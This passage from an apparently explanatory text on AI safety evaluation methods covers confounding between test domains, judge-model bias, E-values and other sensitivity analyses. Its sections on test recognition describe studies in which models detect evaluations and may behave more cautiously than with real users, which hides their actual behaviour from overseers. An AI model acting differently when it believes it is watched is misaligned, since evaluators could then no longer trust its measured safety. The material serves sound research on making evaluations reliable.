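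Choosing anchors is also difficult, and Stewart and colleagues list it among the open problems for small groups of related models. Using several pairs allows a partial check, since each pair gives its own estimate of how far to move the scale. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the two versions in some pairs are not equally difficult. But if all the medical versions are easier by one unit, the estimates will be consistent and all wrong by one unit. The true difference would then be 1 instead of 2, and the medical rate in the example would be 73% instead of 88%.

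## Unmeasured confounders and how to bound their effect

After weighting for format, the model in the invented example gives 80% safe responses in medicine and 75% in cybersecurity. The weighted tests have the same mix of formats, so the balance check shows no difference between them. But suppose that, within each format, half of the medical items and a quarter of the cybersecurity items have an unrecorded feature that raises the safe-response rate by 20 points.

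| Evaluation format | Rate without the feature | Rate with the feature | Medicine (half have it) | Cybersecurity (a quarter have it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 60% | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Open-ended | 80% | 100% | 90% | 85% |

In this version the model treats the two subjects identically, yet the last two columns match the original data exactly. The balance check can't reveal the problem because it covers only recorded features. Weighting for format would partly balance a hidden feature that is correlated with format, but not one that is unrelated to it.

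Exchangeability is the assumption that no unmeasured confounder remains once the measured ones are equal. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that observational data alone cannot test this assumption. Support for it has to come from experiments or from knowledge of how the data came about.

*Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) recounts a medical example of how inadequate adjustment for confounders can mislead. A 1990 review concluded that the available data strongly supported the idea that carotenoids in food reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene. The earlier studies had probably not adjusted well enough for the fact that people who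 take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off to begin with.

### Features an evaluator is likely to miss

Exposure to the test items in training is an obvious candidate for an unmeasured confounder. If the medical items come from a well-known public benchmark and the cybersecurity items from a company's private files, the model is more likely to have seen the medical ones.

Related text may matter too. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) studied 32 older language models and estimated that word pairings in the training data affect the factual answers a model gives. For example, a model asked where Barack Obama was born might answer Chicago because the two names often appear together. These estimates depend on the researchers' own causal diagram, but they suggest that checking only for exact copies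 of test items would understate exposure.

How openly a request states its harm may also be an unmeasured confounder. For example, an evaluator who records only format and length would miss the engineering language in Bugaud's surveillance prompts.

Safety training may also concentrate on some subjects. A developer might have trained a model on thousands of risky medical questions and far fewer requests about hacking. The resulting gap in safety scores is real and should stay in the comparison when a hospital or security firm is choosing a model, but the uneven training is a confounder if a researcher is asking whether one subject is inherently harder to make safe. Outsiders can rarely measure this confounder, since developers often don't disclose even the mix of pretraining data for models whose weights they publish, as König and colleagues note.

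### Judges that err more in one domain

Suppose the true safe-response rate is 80% in both domains. The judge labels every medical response correctly but marks one in 16 safe cybersecurity responses as unsafe. The measured cybersecurity rate is then 80% × 15/16 = 75%, and the five-point gap between the domains is due entirely to the judge's errors.

Errors of that size are plausible. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judge models fixed records of what AI agents had done and changed only the written safety policy. The rewrites that three annotators certified as having the same meaning as the original still changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' normal variation between runs. For three of the four main judges, the most disruptive change was moving the exceptions to the front of the policy.

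If all those changed verdicts went in the same direction, the safe-response rate would move by 9.1 points, more than enough to explain the gap. Changes in opposite directions would partly cancel. The four judges were small, cheap models of the kind testers often use. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess changes under equivalent wording.

The study varied the policy rather than the subject, but the two often change together, since a medical test and a cybersecurity test usually have different policies. A real difference in strictness has an even larger effect. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

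A judge's scores can also depend on information unrelated to a response's content. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to grade a file of responses that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Every agent gave higher scores to responses labelled with the names of more capable models. Evaluators should therefore hide model names from the judge, especially if different models took the two tests.

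### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave more cautiously than it would with a real user. If medical items look more like test questions than cybersecurity items do, the model could appear safer in medicine for that reason alone.

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six open models to decide whether prompts came from a test or from real use, and to explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In models with about 12 billion or more, that share fell to around 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recalling a known benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose from its context.

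If a small model recognises tests mainly by their answer options, adjusting for format removes much of the difference in recognition between domains. A larger model might still recognise a cybersecurity item from its content, which the propensity model has to leave out because it reveals the subject. But the larger models here are still tiny by commercial standards, and the reasons a model gives for recognising a test may not be its real ones.

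Searching a model's responses for remarks about being tested is a poor way to measure whether it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In all six, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could tell test prompts from real users' prompts better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it recognized the test, and the classifier's scores were almost unrelated to what the models wrote. Both studies measure recognition rather than its effect on safety scores, so the size of any resulting bias is unknown.

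### Release dates and undisclosed sizes

When different models take the two tests, their release dates can confound the comparison. König and colleagues describe the same problem in research on training methods. Newer models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, but this doesn't by itself show that their designs are better. Developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resembles benchmark tasks, so release date is tied to both the design and the score.

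Running both domains' tests on the same models controls for the models' dates but not the tests' dates. An older public benchmark has had more time to enter the training data.

Model size is often unmeasured too, because developers of proprietary models routinely keep parameter counts secret, as König and colleagues note. Measured capability can substitute for size only if the capability benchmarks do not have the same exposure problem.

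### Effect times imbalance

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In the simplest case, the hidden feature changes the safe-response rate by the same number of points in both domains, and

bias = effect of the feature × difference in how common it is.

The hidden feature at the start of this section raised safety scores by 20 points and was 25 percentage points more common in medical items. The bias is 20 × 0.25 = 5 points, which is the whole gap. The table shows how much of the −5-point gap would remain for other combinations of effect size and difference in prevalence, if the feature raises safety scores and is more common in medical items.

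| Effect on the safe-response rate | 10 points more common | 25 points more common | 50 points more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | −4.5 | −3.75 | −2.5 |
| 10 points | −4 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 20 points | −3 | 0 | +5 |

An effect of 20 points is large but not far-fetched, since changing the format shifted scores by about that much on the sycophancy questions in Gringras's experiment. Exposure in training looks less able to explain the gap alone. With the largest effect in the *LeakScale* experiment, 10.7 points, exposure would have to be 47 percentage points more common in medicine than in cybersecurity to explain the gap. With the smallest effect, 3.2 points, exposure could not explain it even if the model had seen every medical item and no cybersecurity item.

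However, several weak features can add up. Five unrelated features, each with an effect of 10 points and an imbalance of 10 points, would produce a total bias of 5 points. An evaluator who dismisses each one as too weak could still get the wrong answer.

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar correction in a study of gender bias, subtracting the strength of the confounding times a correlation. It then reports the share of scenarios in which the conclusion holds, which depends on the scenarios the analyst includes. In the table above, medicine remains ahead in six of the nine cells (67%). Without the first row, it remains ahead in three of six (50%), so the full table is more informative than either percentage.

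### Deriving the E-value

Sensitivity analysis began with a dispute about smoking. In 1958, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers got more lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that such a predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to account for the association. Nobody knew of a factor that strong, which supported the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer.

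The E-value is the smallest strength of association, expressed as a ratio, that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the group and the outcome to explain away an observed ratio.

For the running example, take unsafe responses as the outcome. The rate is 25% in cybersecurity and 20% in medicine, so the risk ratio, RR, is 1.25. Suppose there is no real difference between the domains. A hidden feature multiplies the unsafe rate by k and is m times as common in cybersecurity. If a share p of medical items have it, the observed ratio is

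(1 + (k − 1)mp) / (1 + (k − 1)p).

This ratio grows as p grows, but mp is a share and cannot exceed 1. The largest possible ratio therefore occurs when every cybersecurity item has the feature and p = 1/m. Substituting that value gives

largest ratio = km / (k + m − 1).

To explain the data, this must be at least RR. Setting both strengths to the same value E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, or E² − 2·RR·E + RR = 0. The solution above 1 is

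E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For an RR of 1.25, E is 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) = 1.81. In the matching scenario, all cybersecurity items and 55% of medical items have the feature, which raises the unsafe rate from 13.8% to 25%. The medical rate is then 0.55 × 25% + 0.45 × 13.8%, or about 20%.

If the outcome is a safe response instead, the ratio is 80/75 = 1.07 and the E-value is only 1.33. A feature that raises the safe rate from 60% to 80% would produce this gap if all medical items and 75% of cybersecurity items had it. The effect is again 20 points and the imbalance 25. The data and the gap are the same under both codings, but the E-value changes because the ratio of 80% to 60% safe is 1.33, while the corresponding ratio of 40% to 20% unsafe is 2.

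An evaluator could make the same result look more or less robust by choosing which responses to count, so a report should give both E-values. For very large gaps, the choice may matter little. In Bugaud's study, the compliance rates of 85.7% for surveillance and 14.7% for human trafficking give an E-value of about 11 whichever responses are counted. Differences in wording alone are unlikely to confound the comparison that strongly.

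Comparing the domains in the other order does not change the E-value, provided the analyst first inverts any ratio below 1, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises. The formula in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) omits this step. It would give 1.20 for a ratio of 0.80, although the paper's own table correctly lists 1.81.

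These calculations treat the percentages as exact, so analysts usually also compute an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no difference. In the running example, the interval includes the possibility of no difference, so this E-value is 1. Chance could explain the gap without any hidden feature.

### Objections to the E-value

The E-value formula uses only the observed ratio. A study that adjusted for thirty features and one that adjusted for none get the same E-value if their ratios are equal, although a strong hidden confounder is much more likely in the second. Small ratios can also produce E-values that look substantial. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives an E-value of 1.43 for a ratio of 1.1.

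Readers therefore need to know which hidden features are plausible in the field, which they cannot learn from the E-value alone. Two health studies that Xiang and colleagues use as test cases show how much this leaves to judgment. The first, on weight loss and back pain, obtained E-values from 1.32 to 1.92 and described its results as moderately robust. The second, on smoking and lung disease, obtained values from 1.83 to 3.69 and concluded that confounding strong enough to cancel its associations was not very plausible. By the first study's standard, the running example's E-value of 1.81 would also be moderately robust, yet one hidden feature as strong as a large format effect could erase the gap.

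Setting the two strengths equal is also arbitrary. *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) notes that the E-value is a special case of a more general bound. A feature three times as common in cybersecurity would need to raise the unsafe rate by only 43% to explain the ratio of 1.25. An evaluator can address this by reporting several pairs of strengths.

A further limitation is that the method works with ratios. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this kind of analysis as best suited to yes-or-no outcomes on the ratio scale. Safety labels are usually yes-or-no, but people tend to report gaps between domains in percentage points, and a table of effects and imbalances is easier to read for such gaps.

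Tyler VanderWeele, who introduced the E-value with Peng Ding, answered some of the criticism with Maya Mathur in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (2020). They accept that a critical survey had documented real misuse, but point out that 52 of the survey's 69 comparison papers without E-values apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. This is a good argument for doing some sensitivity analysis, though it doesn't show that the E-value is the best kind.

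Without any assumptions about the hidden feature, the range is too wide to be useful. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) reproduces an assumption-free bound by Arvid Sjölander. In the running example, that bound would allow the true ratio of unsafe rates to be anywhere from 0.21 to 6.25.

### The marginal sensitivity model

Zhao and colleagues developed a method that works directly with inverse-probability weights. It starts from the propensity score e(x), which would become e(x,u) if the evaluator could also see the hidden feature u. The marginal sensitivity model assumes that the odds implied by the two probabilities differ by at most a factor Λ, which the analyst chooses:

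1/Λ ≤ [e(x,u) / (1 − e(x,u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ.

When Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. When Λ is larger, a cybersecurity item's weight can be 1 + z(1 − e)/e and a medical item's weight can be 1 + ze/(1 − e), for any z from 1/Λ to Λ. Setting z to 1 gives the ordinary weights.

The software then finds the weights that make the gap as large or as small as possible. This is easy for yes-or-no labels. To make cybersecurity look as safe as the model allows, the software sets z to Λ for safe cybersecurity responses and to 1/Λ for unsafe ones, then does the reverse in medicine. With Λ = 1.2, a safe multiple-choice item in cybersecurity gets a weight of 5.8 instead of 5, and an unsafe one gets 4.33.

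| Λ | Possible gap, cybersecurity minus medicine |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5 points |
| 1.1 | −8.3 to −1.7 points |
| 1.2 | −11.3 to +1.2 points |
| 1.5 | −19.2 to +8.7 points |
| 2 | −29.4 to +18.0 points |

The range first includes zero at a Λ of about 1.16, which is a small departure from exchangeability. At that value, a multiple-choice item's probability of coming from the cybersecurity test could be between 17.7% and 22.5% instead of exactly 20%.

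The E-value of 1.81 seems more reassuring because it limits both the imbalance and the effect of the hidden feature. The marginal sensitivity model limits only the imbalance, so it allows for a feature that completely determines whether a response is safe. Such a feature has an effect of 100 points, so an imbalance of only 5 points would explain the gap. The ranges are also wider than necessary because the altered weights no longer balance format exactly. Keeping that balance would raise the threshold from about 1.16 to about 1.26, which is still small.

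Zhao and colleagues use the bootstrap to include sampling error. They find the smallest and largest possible estimates in each resample, then take the 2.5th percentile of the smallest and the 97.5th percentile of the largest. If several models answer each item, the evaluator would again have to resample whole items.

Safety tests would need this adaptation and several others. According to Frauen and colleagues, how to fit sensitivity analysis to the structure of model evaluation is "largely open".

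### Comparing hidden features with measured ones

All of these methods require a judgment about how strong a hidden feature could be, and the measured features can serve as a benchmark for that judgment. In the running example, adjusting for format moved the gap by 12 points, from +7 to −5. A hidden feature would need only about 40% as much influence (5/12) to remove the remaining gap. For example, it could have an effect of 13 points and an imbalance of 39 points, compared with 20 and 60 for format.

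An evaluator who has measured several features can leave out one at a time and see how much the gap changes. If the most influential feature changes it by only 1 point, a hidden feature would have to be unusually strong to change it by 5. This argument depends on having measured the features that matter most, because a long list of trivial features would make any result look robust.

### Negative controls

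A negative control is a comparison in which the real difference should be zero, so any gap indicates bias. Landesberg and Narayan cite a 2010 paper by Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen on using such controls to detect confounding in observational studies. The method also suits safety tests well because evaluators can create their own controls.

To test the judge, an evaluator could attach the same plain refusal to 200 harmful requests from each domain. Under a policy that treats refusal as safe, the judge should rate all of these responses as safe. If it does so for 99% of them in medicine and 94% in cybersecurity, it is treating the domains differently. The evaluator should not simply subtract those 5 points from the gap in safety scores, since the judge may make different errors on longer, more ambiguous responses.

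To check for uneven safety training, the evaluator could run both tests on a model that has had no safety training. Any gap in that model's scores must have another cause, such as the judge or the wording of the items. To check the testing software, the evaluator could add the same neutral questions to both tests.

A clean result rules out only the biases that the control could have revealed. For example, a control that uses plain refusals would not reveal that a judge misunderstands technical advice.

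### Which problems more data can fix

Judging more responses does not remove a judge's bias, but human labels on a random sample of them can correct for it. In each domain, the corrected rate is

corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample,

where a label is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Suppose a large cybersecurity test has a judged rate of 75%, and people check 400 of the responses. If they find 20 safe responses that the judge marked unsafe and no errors in the other direction, the correction is 20/400, or 5 points, with a margin of error of about 2. The corrected rate is 80%. Medicine needs its own sample, because the judge may make different errors there. If the evaluator weights the items for format, the sampled corrections need the same treatment. The invented tests are so small that people could simply label all 200 responses.

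New items, written to the same specification as the old ones and kept off the internet, can control for exposure in training. If the medical rate falls from 80% on the old items to 75% on the new ones while cybersecurity stays at 75%, exposure is a likely explanation for the gap, although the new medical items might be harder. Estimating the gap on new items to within 5 points would take about 530 items per domain, assuming both sets have the same mix of formats.

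Another approach is to give every model similar practice before the test. König and colleagues describe research that did this by training models further on task-relevant data. They warn that the test then measures how well a model adapts rather than what it originally learned, and for safety the extra training might itself change the behaviour being tested.

How openly a request states its harmful aim is easier to deal with, because the prompts are already available. Two people who do not know the models' scores can rate each request for openness, and the evaluator can add the ratings to the propensity model. This works only if each domain contains both open and disguised requests.

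Test recognition is harder to remove. Singh and Chaudhary edited 200 prompts that models had identified as tests and also altered the models' internal activity. On average, this changed the models' classification from test to real use about 70% of the time, compared with 48% for editing alone. An outside evaluator can edit prompts for any model but usually has no access to a proprietary model's internal activity. The evaluator would also have to measure the safety scores again on the edited prompts, because a change in a model's classification may or may not change its response.
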